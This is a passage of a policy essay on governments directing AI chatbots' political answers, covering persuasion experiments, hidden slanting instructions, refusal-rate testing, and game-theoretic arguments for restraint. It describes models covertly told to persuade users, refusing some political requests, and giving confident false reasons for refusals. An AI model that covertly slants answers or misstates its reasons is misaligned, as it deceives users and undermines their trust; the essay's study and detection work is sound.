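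A large developer can survive such a risk and pay for lawsuits in two courts, but a small one that depends on a federal contract might run out of money before a judge rules. Even a clear victory may bring no compensation. After the Supreme Court ruled for the NRA, an appeals court decided in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

Other companies also learn from a dispute like this. Trade associations for government contractors told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. A government that wanted a particular political answer could also use competition between suppliers, since it would need only one capable company to agree.

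A company can also comply without telling anyone. It might decide that one answer about overdose deaths isn't worth a dispute and change it in the next round of post-training. A court would then have no order to strike down, and the company, the only party able to prove that an official had asked for the change, would have chosen not to sue.

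## Would directed answers change what people believe?

A directed answer can affect a user in three ways. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the disputed election in Maravia, the invented country with the missing tally sheets. The chatbot might argue that the vote was fair and convince them. It might leave out the tally sheets, so they never learn of a reason to doubt the result. If they already doubt it and ask for help with a petition for a recount, the chatbot might refuse, and they might give up. Researchers have studied persuasion in very large experiments, but they know little about the effects of omissions and refusals.

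### A conversation meant to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after chatting for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side. On average, they moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than people who had no such conversation. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

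Post-training and instructions affected persuasiveness more than model size did. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart, while a tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.6 points. Giving the model personal information about the user added less than one point. The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Using a second model, trained to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies, raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9. That matched one version of GPT-4o, so a government would not need the most advanced model to persuade people.

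Accuracy fell as persuasion improved. Overall, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent when it was told to supply facts. The most persuasive combination of methods moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at first, but nearly 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, however, since a model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one told to supply it. A company could probably move opinion with mostly true claims, as long as its model chose those that favoured the government.

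*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* the same month, reports a second set of experiments, which tested chatbots before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and before a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. The American experiment had more than 2,000 participants. About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Across the experiments, Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but users of a directed chatbot generally would not.

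Newer models can be more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), elite debaters who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance moved people 8.3 points in text conversations, and AI models moved them 4.6 points more than that. In a later experiment, a model lost its advantage over specially coached debaters when it had to write as slowly and briefly as a person. This fits the earlier finding that models persuade by supplying a lot of information quickly.

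All these models were told to persuade, and a model without that instruction seems to persuade much less. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), 1,523 Americans discussed policy issues with various models. Telling a model to argue for one side shifted attitudes by more than 10 points compared with an ordinary conversation. The ordinary conversations had no detectable effect, even though the models leaned one way on many issues. The favourable tone that models pick up from state-coordinated media may therefore persuade fewer readers than a deliberate instruction would. But the participants were Americans discussing American issues, and people may be easier to influence when the subject is a foreign country they know little about.

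### A hidden slant in everyday use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much a company could change people's political views by secretly changing the instructions of a chatbot they use for ordinary tasks, rather than one they are paid to argue with about politics. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota.

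All participants first used the chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could add a sentence or two when a conversation touched on jobs, money or welfare, but at most once per conversation. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

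The hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.49. When the researchers treated a question about payments of $1,500 a month as a vote, the hidden arguments shifted support by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw a mention, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested questions halfway through to steer people towards economics. But this can't be the whole explanation, because even among people who received an argument because of the instruction, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of an open conversation. A passing remark in a chat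 about household bills is probably a weak way to persuade.

Unlike these hidden arguments, a directed answer usually reaches a user who has asked about the subject. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues comes closer to that situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly gave some a positive view and others a balanced one. The positive version moved opinions about half as much as the open argument on basic income did, and some of the effect remained three weeks later. The comparison is rough because the topics differ, but it suggests that a slanted answer to a direct question changes opinions more than a remark slipped into another conversation.

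The main experiment may also understate what a determined government could do. The researchers gave the chatbot a deliberately mild instruction and did not use post-training or slanted search results. But they chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, so opinions on a well-known president would probably move less.

### Noticing a slant, and the effect of warnings

Users of the secretly instructed chatbot noticed only a slight difference. On five-point scales, they rated it about 0.13 points higher than other users did for "trying to persuade" them and 0.12 points higher for bias. They trusted and used it as much as the others did, but were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They had agreed to take part in a study that might expose them to persuasion, so ordinary users might notice even less.

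A slanted model can also influence people when it helps them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, and it influenced the opinions in their posts and their answers to a later survey. Someone who uses a directed model to draft a letter about a government policy might be influenced in the same way without asking it a political question.

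Warnings about AI do little to make writers more careful. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) tested disclaimers, such as a warning that AI tends to make writers' political opinions seem more extreme. Writers who saw a disclaimer edited the AI's paragraphs no more often than those who saw none, and were just as likely to prefer the AI's versions to their own.

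Warnings work better in a conversation. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in opinion by about half. Telling people which side the model would argue for made no significant further difference. The warning did not significantly reduce general trust in AI.

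Suspicion of bias also makes accurate answers less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that ChatGPT's corrections of mistaken beliefs were 28 percent less effective when people were first told that it was biased against their party. A government would lose some of its influence if people knew it was directing a chatbot's answers, but a politician could also weaken a chatbot's accurate corrections by calling the chatbot biased.

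### What readers never learn

Leaving out a fact can serve a government's purpose without changing anyone's mind. Someone who never hears about Maravia's missing tally sheets goes on thinking what they thought before, so surveys before and after the conversation would show no effect. To measure the loss, researchers would have to give one group a full answer and a similar group a censored one, then test what each group knew.

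Direct tests of whether directed answers change beliefs are hard to find, even for Chinese models. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* warns that DeepSeek's answers may leave users believing they have complete information, but it presents evidence only about the model, not its readers. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also measures the model's slant. To show that such a slant matters, it cites a result from an experiment in which undecided American voters talked to ChatGPT.

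The nearest evidence comes from other media. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. They reported in 2019 that access alone did not lead the students to look for politically sensitive information. But when the researchers also temporarily encouraged students to read foreign news, many kept reading it afterwards, and their knowledge, beliefs and political attitudes changed. Censored information can therefore matter a great deal to people who see it, but few people look for information they do not know is missing.

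*Foreign influencer operations* (2026) cites a 19-country study that found that watching CGTN, China's international state broadcaster, changed viewers' attitudes towards China.

Chatbot users could find some omissions by reading the sources, but only 4 percent regularly click through to the original articles, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

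### When the model will not help

Experiments on persuasion also reveal little about refusals, because changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models urge British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first of two experiments and by 19.7 in the second.

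The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective way to get people to sign. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, and increased signing mainly among those who did.

People who ask a chatbot for a protest flyer or a petition usually support the cause already. If encouragement from a model makes them more likely to act, then a refusal, or advice to stay at home, might make some of them less likely to act. But the experiment didn't test this, and the two effects may not be equal. As with older censorship, determined people would find another way, but someone who was only half decided might drop the idea. A survey of political opinions would not detect that change in behavior.

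### How often people ask about politics

Chatbots are still a minor source of news. The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report for 2026, which surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, found that 10 percent use them for news each week, up from 7 percent a year earlier, according to the University of Oxford. Press Gazette notes that their use for news is not rising in the United Kingdom and the United States. Social media and video networks reach 54 percent of people with news, television 52 percent and news websites 51 percent, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). These audiences overlap, so many people have other sources that could contradict a chatbot.

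Politics is also a small part of what people discuss with chatbots. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week. About 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting. Users asked for advice on how to vote in only about 0.01 percent of the conversations, or roughly 25.

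These shares rise when the answers matter most. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, about 10 percent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5 percent concerned elections. People were also much more likely to ask for help choosing in obscure contests, such as judicial races or ballot measures. Voters have few other sources in those contests, so a slanted answer could have more influence.

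Some users want chatbots to tell them what to do. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude how to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor of Los Angeles. Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city council member. No government had any part in that answer, but it shows how directly a chatbot can affect a vote.

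There is therefore a fairly good case that directed answers would have only small effects in elections. Most people seldom discuss politics with a chatbot, have other sources of information, and discount a source they know is partisan. The last reason is the weakest, because users may not know that a government shaped the answer.

### From an effect to a number of votes

A hypothetical referendum shows how much the estimate of switched votes depends on the assumptions. Suppose 10 million voters use a chatbot whose developer has agreed to favour the government's side. Half of them already support that side, which leaves 5 million whose votes could change. The number who switch is the number of people counted, times the effect on each group, times the share of the effect that lasts until the vote. The effects below are those Velez and colleagues measured for basic income.

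| Assumption | People counted | Effect | Changed votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot slips arguments into everyday conversations | 5 million | 1 point | 50,000 |
| Everyone has one open argument with it just before voting | 5 million | 21 points | 1,050,000 |
| One person in 100 has such an argument just before voting | 50,000 | 21 points | 10,500 |
| One person in 100 has it a month earlier, and 40 percent of the effect lasts | 50,000 | 8.4 points | 4,200 |

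The first estimate already allows for people who never saw an argument, but it is very uncertain. The experiment's margin of error runs from a 1.6-point shift against the chatbot's side to a 3.7-point shift in its favour, or from 80,000 votes lost to 185,000 gained. If 50,000 people switched sides, the gap between the sides would change by 100,000 votes, which would decide only a close referendum.

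The result depends most on how many people have a real political conversation. Only that number changes between the second and third rows, and the result falls by a factor of 100. The usage figures measure conversations, not people, so they do not show which row is more realistic. If election questions were spread evenly among users at the September rate of 0.51 percent, someone who had 100 conversations during the campaign would have about a 40 percent chance of asking about the election at least once. In practice, the same politically interested people probably ask most of the questions, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

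The table is also based on the assumption that voters hear nothing from the other side. If a rival chatbot argued the opposite case equally well, many of the changes might cancel out. That would be less likely if the government had pressed every large developer to make its chatbot give the same answer.

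## Should citizens fear this power in their opponents' hands?

A voter might be pleased if a government they trust made chatbots correct false claims about vaccines or elections. The usual warning to such a voter is that somebody else will run the government one day. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Offices change hands, so your side will eventually lose.
2. A power over AI answers passes to whoever wins.
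3. The winners will use it against you.
4. You will then lose more than you gain from the power now.
5. You should therefore deny it to everyone, including your own side.

The argument works even if everything your side wants chatbots to write is true. A government that corrected only real falsehoods would still leave its successor a staffed office, a legal theory and companies used to taking instructions. The first step is hard to dispute in the United States, where the presidency changed parties in 2017, 2021 and 2025. The later steps are less certain, and many people who warn about their opponents never get to the fifth step.

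### Warnings from both parties

In December 2024 a subcommittee of the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee published *Censorship's Next Frontier*. Representative Harriet Hageman, one of its members, quotes from the report in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* (2026). The report accused the Biden administration of pressing AI companies to "advance equity" and to reduce "harmful and biased outputs", and said companies had "raced to comply" and had let officials inspect new models before release. Less than eight months later, a Republican president signed the order against "woke" AI.

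Hageman has since introduced a bill that would let citizens sue federal officials who use AI to violate their right to free speech. It would apply to Republican officials too, and Hageman was promoting it while a Republican was president, which fits the fifth step. But the bill seems aimed at officials who censor people with AI, and it may not cover an official who presses a company to change a chatbot's answer.

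The Senate Commerce Committee drew a similar lesson from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which Congress created with bipartisan support in 2018, during Trump's first term. In the committee's view, the Biden administration turned the agency into a censor of social media, and lawmakers should remember this before they create new agencies for AI. Whether the agency broke the law is disputed, but the committee's account describes the second step, in which one government builds an office for a purpose that nearly everyone supports and the next uses it for another.

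Other conservatives apply the warning only to their opponents. In Townhall's *Regulation of AI Is Not the Answer*, John and Andy Schlafly predicted that Democratic states would censor chatbots' answers on abortion and on medical treatment for transgender minors. They supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The ban would have bound Republican states too, but left the federal government, which their own side had just won control of, free to regulate AI.

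Critics of Trump's order made the same kind of complaint. Jim Secreto, a former official in Biden's Commerce Department, compared the order to China's methods and expected companies to censor themselves to keep their contracts, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Trump’s order to block ‘woke’ AI in government*. He objected to what Trump would do with the power, not to what a later Democrat might do. Purnell and Thierer of the R Street Institute, however, predicted that future administrations would use the FTC's proposal for their own political ends.

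Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist at the FTC, thinks the order creates little power for a later administration to inherit. He told the same reporters that it doesn't require companies to produce particular answers and lets them keep an ideological agenda if they disclose it. That is a fair reading of the order, but the Energy Department's contract clause later left out part of the exception for disclosure, so even a modest power can grow before another administration inherits it.

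Andrew Bailey has both opposed government pressure on technology companies and exerted it. FIRE points out that he represented Missouri in its lawsuit over federal pressure on social networks before he threatened OpenAI.

### Patel and Ball

Some of the most general versions of the argument appeared in March 2026, after the Department of War tried to punish Anthropic for limiting the military's use of Claude. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that people who want AI regulation for safety reasons are handing a future despot a "fully loaded bazooka". Patel worries about how officials could apply the vocabulary of AI safety. They could use a ban on models that pose a "mass persuasion risk" against a model that tells users the government's tariff policy is misguided, or a ban on "autonomy risk" against one that refuses to help prosecute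 the president's enemies. Patel expects people to get most of their information, and their advice on how to vote, through AI, and so ranks mass surveillance only about tenth among the frightening things a government could do with control of these systems.

Dean Ball helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan but later opposed the administration's treatment of Anthropic. He writes in *Clawed* that American policymaking has become more arbitrary with each administration, and warns readers not to assume that "democratic" control means control by the government. Some readers on the left took this as an attack on Trump alone. But Ball told the economist Russ Roberts (2026) that Democrats would probably do "all the same stuff in a somewhat more gentlemanly, technocratic fashion".

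In *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* (2026), the journalist Ezra Klein asked Ball what might happen if a Democrat such as Gavin Newsom became president in 2029 and inherited this power. Elon Musk's company xAI designs its models to be less liberal than others, so the new administration might declare them a risk to its systems, as Trump's did with Claude. Ball thought the worry could be real, and he did not object to a government refusing to buy a model it distrusts. But a government that destroys a company over its model's values is deciding which values AI may have, and Ball wants private actors to decide that.

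### Working the numbers

The fourth step compares a gain with a loss, and a simple calculation shows what it depends on. It needs four quantities:

- p is the chance that your side holds office in the coming term.
- b is your gain if your side holds office and uses the power.
- h is your harm if your opponents hold office and use it.
- q is the chance that your opponents would take the power even if your side had refused it.

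If your side creates the power, you gain b with probability p and suffer h with probability 1−p, so on average the choice is worth p·b − (1−p)·h. If your side refuses, you gain nothing, and you suffer h only if your opponents win and take the power anyway. Refusing is therefore worth −(1−p)·q·h. Using the power beats refusing it when

p·b > (1−p)(1−q)·h.

Suppose the election is a coin toss (p = 0.5) and the harm is three times the gain (b = 1, h = 3).

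| Chance that opponents take the power anyway (q) | Value of using it | Value of refusing it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0 | Refuse |
| 50% | −1.00 | −0.75 | Refuse |
| 67% (two thirds) | −1.00 | −1.00 | Equal |
| 80% | −1.00 | −1.20 | Use |

If refusing this power ensures that your opponents won't have it either, you should refuse. If they are more than two-thirds likely to take it regardless, refusing gives up more expected gain than the expected harm it prevents. That threshold depends on each side's chance of holding office and on how large the harm is relative to the gain. It falls to 50 percent if your side has a 60 percent chance of holding office, and rises to 90 percent if both sides are equally likely to win but the harm is ten times the gain.

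The formula assumes the third step, that opponents who inherit the power are certain to use it. Suppose instead that there is an 80 percent chance they would use it if they inherited it, and a 50 percent chance they would build it themselves if they didn't. Your restraint then lowers the risk by 30 percentage points. With the same even election and the same b and h, using the power gains you 0.5 on average and adds 0.45 in expected harm, so using it is slightly better for you than restraint.

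The gain also differs between citizens and party leaders. If your side makes chatbots hide the side effects of a drug it has promoted, you won't learn about them either. For many supporters, b may be close to zero or negative. If b is negative, you never benefit from the power, so you have a reason to oppose it without considering your opponents.

The last column of the table compares only two choices, using the power and giving it up alone. A law that reliably stopped both sides would be worth zero in every row, which is better than using the power in any of them. Such a law is better than using the power whenever (1−p)·h is greater than p·b, whatever the value of q. The argument therefore makes a stronger case for a rule that binds everyone than for one party giving up the power and hoping the other will follow.

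### If the power helps its holder stay in office

So far p, your side's chance of holding office, has been fixed, but a government might use chatbots to improve its chances of re-election. Suppose control of AI answers raises p from 50 to 60 percent. Using the power is then worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, which is better than refusing once q passes 40 percent, instead of two thirds. If p rises to 75 percent, using the power is at least as good as refusing whatever your opponents would do. The more the power helps a party stay in office, the harder it is for that party to give up, because its opponents are less likely to get the chance to use it.

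The same advantage makes defeat much worse. A government with an even chance of winning each election stays in office for two terms on average, while one with a 75 percent chance stays for four. If your opponents do you 3 units of harm per term, the total harm rises from 6 units to 12.

How far chatbots could help a government keep office is uncertain, as the wide range of estimates in the referendum example showed.

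The argument gives leaders no reason to hold back if they never expect to lose office. China's Communist Party, for example, does not expect an opposition to take over its keyword lists. Chinese citizens have plenty to fear from this power, but they cannot act on that fear through elections.

### Why rulers sometimes accept limits

Political scientists have long studied a similar question, why governments tolerate judges who can overrule them. A well-known answer is that politicians accept limits as a kind of insurance. They give up some power while in office so that judges will protect them when they are out of office.

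Rasmusen and Ramseyer (2001), in *When are Judges and Bureaucrats Left Independent?*, describe this as a repeated game between parties that take turns in government. Each party leaves the judges alone because it wants the other to do the same when it governs. A party that expects to win every election has much less reason to. They use this account to explain why federal judges in the United States have had a different relationship with politicians than judges in Japan, where the Liberal Democratic Party governed for most of the postwar period.

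In *When the Devil Turns …*, Stephenson (2003) argues that such a bargain requires close enough political competition, moderate enough judicial rulings, and parties that look ahead and dislike risk. The dislike of risk matters for the fourth step of the argument. A bet with equal chances of gaining 1 or losing 1 averages zero, but a cautious person would rather have zero for certain. A risk-averse party may therefore accept limits even if its opponents would do it no more harm than it would do them.

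Tom Ginsburg developed the insurance idea in his 2003 book *Judicial Review in New Democracies*, which compares Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia. South Korea had the strongest constitutional court of the three. Politicians there designed it when no party could be sure of winning elections.

The Japanese evidence supports the theory only in part. Among Japanese judges who began their careers in the 1960s, those who had joined a leftist group rose more slowly up the pay scale, as one would expect under a dominant conservative party. But *Predicting Court Outcomes through Political Preferences* (Ramseyer 2008) describes Japan's Supreme Court justices as about as independent as American ones, unlike the judges below them. The LDP's confidence in winning can't explain that difference by itself, because the LDP was in power over both groups. Ramseyer (2009) found that when the LDP briefly lost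 power in the mid-1990s, prime ministers from other parties did not appoint justices with different policy preferences. *The Japanese Judiciary* (Ramseyer 2019) also gives a milder account of the lower courts, in which administrators mostly use their control over careers to reward good work and seldom see a need to punish opposition politics, because few judges give them cause.

In *Interpose Your Friendly Hand*, Whittington (2005) argues that rulers may also support strong courts because sympathetic judges can remove obstacles to their programme. A government with that motive has no reason to protect judges who rule against it. Fear of losing office does not always produce restraint. Israel held five elections in under four years, and the coalition that won the last one tried to curb the Supreme Court. Roberts, who lives there, recalls that both sides in the dispute called themselves democratic.

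American parties take turns in power, so the theory suggests that they should be willing to limit control over AI answers. But such a bargain lasts only if each side can see when the other breaks it. Court judgments are public, but an official's phone call to an AI company may never become public. FIRE has proposed a law that would make federal officials disclose their communications with services such as chatbots about moderating content, which would make violations easier to see.

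Politicians may also be too impatient for the bargain. Ball describes presidents who try to achieve every goal through their existing powers because they can count on only one term. A president who cannot run again has even less reason to worry about how a successor will use the powers he leaves behind. The office that controlled AI answers would probably be more like a government department than a court, and Rasmusen and Ramseyer's theory has to explain why politicians treat senior bureaucrats differently from judges.

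### Would restraint stop a determined opponent?

Opponents of restraint can argue that q is already high, because a president has many ways to hurt an AI company without any new law. Patel lists permits for the power plants that data centres need, antitrust enforcement, and contracts with the companies that supply Anthropic's chips and funding. In the Anthropic dispute, the Department of War threatened to use two laws written for other purposes. One, from 2018, was meant to keep parts from the Chinese company Huawei out of American weapons. The other, from 1950, was meant to keep steel mills and munitions factories running during the Korean War.

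Voluntary limits did not hold up well in that dispute. The Biden administration accepted Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in 2024, and the Trump administration kept them when it expanded the contract in July 2025. Ball told Roberts that a new under secretary then reviewed the contract and decided that the department could not accept the limits.

The same history supports the argument's second step, however, because it shows officials reusing laws long after their original purpose has passed. Patel asks why anyone would also give such officials a law designed for controlling AI. Old laws fit AI badly, which gives a company arguments to use in court, and it might have fewer arguments against a statute written to control AI answers.

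Courts are the restraint most likely to outlast one government. Ball calls them the only branch that still functions, and suggests that expecting a lawsuit gives even a cynical official a reason to act as if the rules applied. But judges depend on the executive to carry out their rulings, and Ball believes both Biden and Trump have ignored parts of rulings they disliked.

A good example alone probably does little to lower q. The example of Missouri's own lawsuit did not deter Bailey. A statute or a court ruling should do more, because a successor would have to repeal it, defy it or find a way around it, all of which take time and attract attention.

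### Companies that nobody elected

One objection is that if officials may not decide what AI models do, company executives will, and voters can't remove executives. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, makes this objection in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, published during the Anthropic dispute. He argues that questions of surveillance and war belong to Congress and the president, not to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

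Amodei has compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson also argues that if AI is that powerful, no government will tolerate a private company that builds it and sets terms for the military. Thompson concludes that Anthropic must accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy it or remove Amodei. Thompson does not want the company destroyed, and would deal with surveillance through new laws and stronger oversight.

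Ball replies to Klein that every company, including the bank JPMorgan, is independent of the government in this sense. Ball argues that Thompson's position, taken seriously, leads to nationalising the AI companies, and that people who hold it should say whether they want that. Patel compares AI to industrialisation, which also produced terrible weapons. Free countries banned or regulated those weapons but did not give the state control of every factory. Patel accepts that private control would be intolerable if a single company could build an unbeatable army, but expects several companies to stay roughly level with one another. Rob Wiblin, a podcaster who has long called for more oversight of AI, thinks Thompson may well be right about how powerful governments behave. But Wiblin (2026) objects that predicting such behaviour does not justify it.

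Thompson's case is much stronger for weapons than for political answers. Voters elect leaders to command the army but not to edit newspapers. A government that decides what models write about politics also shapes the information voters use to judge it. A company executive may slant a model's answers too, but a dissatisfied user can switch to a competitor the same day.

Competition protects users better against government control of what chatbots say than against surveillance. Patel points out that a government that wants to watch its citizens needs only one capable model, and could use an open one if every company refused. To control what citizens read, it would have to influence most of the chatbots they use. This protection would weaken if one company dominated the market or if all the large ones feared the same regulator.

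### Rules that citizens might still want

Taken literally, the argument would also rule out police forces and tax offices, because opponents inherit those too, so its supporters need a reason to treat AI answers differently. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen accused people who wanted government control of AI of changing their minds as soon as they got it. Wiblin answers that a person can support a law that lets a fire chief close streets in an emergency and still object when the chief closes them to collect bribes.

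Patel concedes that some regulation of AI is inevitable and could do good. Safety work costs money and slows a company down, so a careful company may fall behind unless its rivals have to do the same. Patel admits not knowing how to design a regulator that wouldn't tempt a despot, and prefers bans on specific harmful uses, such as cyberattacks, along with laws that limit the government's own use of AI.

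This suggests testing a rule by asking what an official would have to judge to enforce it, and what a hostile official could do with that judgment.

| Rule | What officials must judge | What a hostile successor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may use AI to carry out cyberattacks | Whether someone attacked a computer system | Harass security researchers, but hardly touch political answers |
| Models must not manipulate users | Which arguments count as manipulation | Ban a model that criticises the government's tariffs |
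| Models sold to agencies must avoid "ideological dogmas" | Which beliefs are dogmas | Replace the present list with its own |
| Officials must disclose what they ask of AI companies | Whether they made a request | Very little, since the duty falls on the successor's own officials |

By this test, a citizen can support the first and last rules without fearing their opponents any less. The second rule might protect people from real harm, but it would need a definition narrow enough for a judge to tell fraud from an unwelcome opinion.

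### When one side seems more dangerous

Many citizens would reject the symmetry in the argument because they believe their own side would use the power to correct lies and the other side would use it to spread them. If they are right about the other side, h is larger, which is normally a reason for more restraint. But ruthless opponents are also more likely to take the power even if no one has set a precedent, which raises q.

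The two effects work against each other. Suppose again that the election is even and the gain is 1. Against moderate opponents, with h = 3 and q = 30 percent, using the power is worth −1 and refusing it −0.45, so refusing is better. Against ruthless opponents, with h = 10 and q = 95 percent, using it is worth −4.5 and refusing it −4.75, so using it is better. The citizens who most fear the other side may therefore have the weakest reason to hold back alone.

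Supporters of both parties can reason this way about each other. If both act on this reasoning, each will give the other good evidence that its fears were justified. Even against ruthless opponents, and with only an even chance of holding, a law that binds both sides would be worth −2.5, compared with −4.5 for using the power first. A party can usually pass such a law only while it holds office, when it has the most to give up.

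## Can directed answers be detected, reversed or prevented?

A law that binds both parties works only if someone can tell when a government has broken it. Outsiders can detect blunt refusals with fairly short tests, and researchers who have a model's weights can often recover the facts it withholds. Small slants are much harder to find. No test of a model can show that an official asked for a particular answer, so some safeguards have to apply to officials and companies instead.

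### What each kind of access reveals

Suppose a newspaper suspects that a chatbot has begun to protect the president of Maravia. Its reporters can test this with paired prompts, asking for the same satirical poem about that president and about other leaders. They can repeat the test every month to catch a sudden change. If the company sells developers direct access to the model, the reporters can also test the model without the chatbot's own system prompt.

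Outsiders can't go much further with a closed model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that they cannot tell whether its behaviour comes from the weights or from a separate filter, and that open weights make the two easier to separate.

| What the tester can use | What a test can find | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The public chatbot | Refusals, large slants and sudden changes | Which layer is responsible |
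| Direct access to the model, with the tester's own system prompt | Whether the behaviour persists without the chatbot's instructions | Whether the company still applies hidden filters |
| The weights | Whether the model contains facts that it withholds | Whether anyone intended the restriction |
| Company records | Training examples, keyword lists and messages from officials | Conversations that nobody wrote down |

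### How many questions a test needs

In the Oversight Board's tests, models refused 34 percent of requests to criticise restrictive governments and 14 percent for permissive ones. To plan a test for a gap of that size, researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. If the two refusal rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of prompts needed in each group is roughly

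n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The 7.84 comes from the 5 and 80 percent targets. For rates of 34 and 14 percent, the part in square brackets is 0.345 and the squared gap is 0.04, so the test needs about 70 prompts per group. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, small gaps need far more prompts:

| Refusal rates | Prompts needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 34% and 14% | About 70 |
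| 24% and 14% | About 240 |
| 19% and 14% | About 860 |
| 16% and 14% | About 5,000 |

A computer can easily send 5,000 prompts, but the prompts must be independent. Sending one question 5,000 times shows only how the model treats that question, and it is hard to write thousands of independent questions about one government.

Very small tests can give badly wrong results. Frank first compared models using eight questions about China and eight matching questions about other countries. Moonshot's Kimi K2 refused or evaded the Chinese questions far more often, with a gap of 88 points. When Frank used 32 questions of each kind, the gap fell to 9 points. Baidu's Ernie refused or evaded the questions about other countries more often in the first test, by 50 points, but the Chinese questions more often in the larger test, by 74 points.

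In the larger test, four of the 38 models with usable results had gaps of more than 20 points. One was Nova, from the American company Amazon. Frank can only suggest that its training data might be the cause. By the formula, 32 questions per group are enough to detect a gap of about 30 points if the lower rate is 14 percent, so some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

Refusals are easy to count, but to measure a slant, a person or an AI has to judge every answer, and AI judges make mistakes in both directions. Frank found that AI judges reported two to three times as much political evasion as human raters did, while those in the study of Qwen's image models missed more than half of the slanted replies. If a judge misses half of the slanted replies, true rates of 16 and 14 percent look like 8 and 7 percent, and the test then needs about 11,000 prompts per group to tell the two rates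 apart.

### Why the model's own explanation is poor evidence

If a user asks the model why it refused, the stated reason may be false, as it was when Claude refused to write a flyer against President Erdogan. The Oversight Board warns that models state such reasons with confidence.

A model explains its answers the same way it writes any other text, by producing words that are likely to follow. Post-training changes the model's weights but leaves no record for it to consult. But the model receives instructions in a system prompt along with the user's message, which may be why Grok could tell a user about its instructions on South Africa in May 2025.

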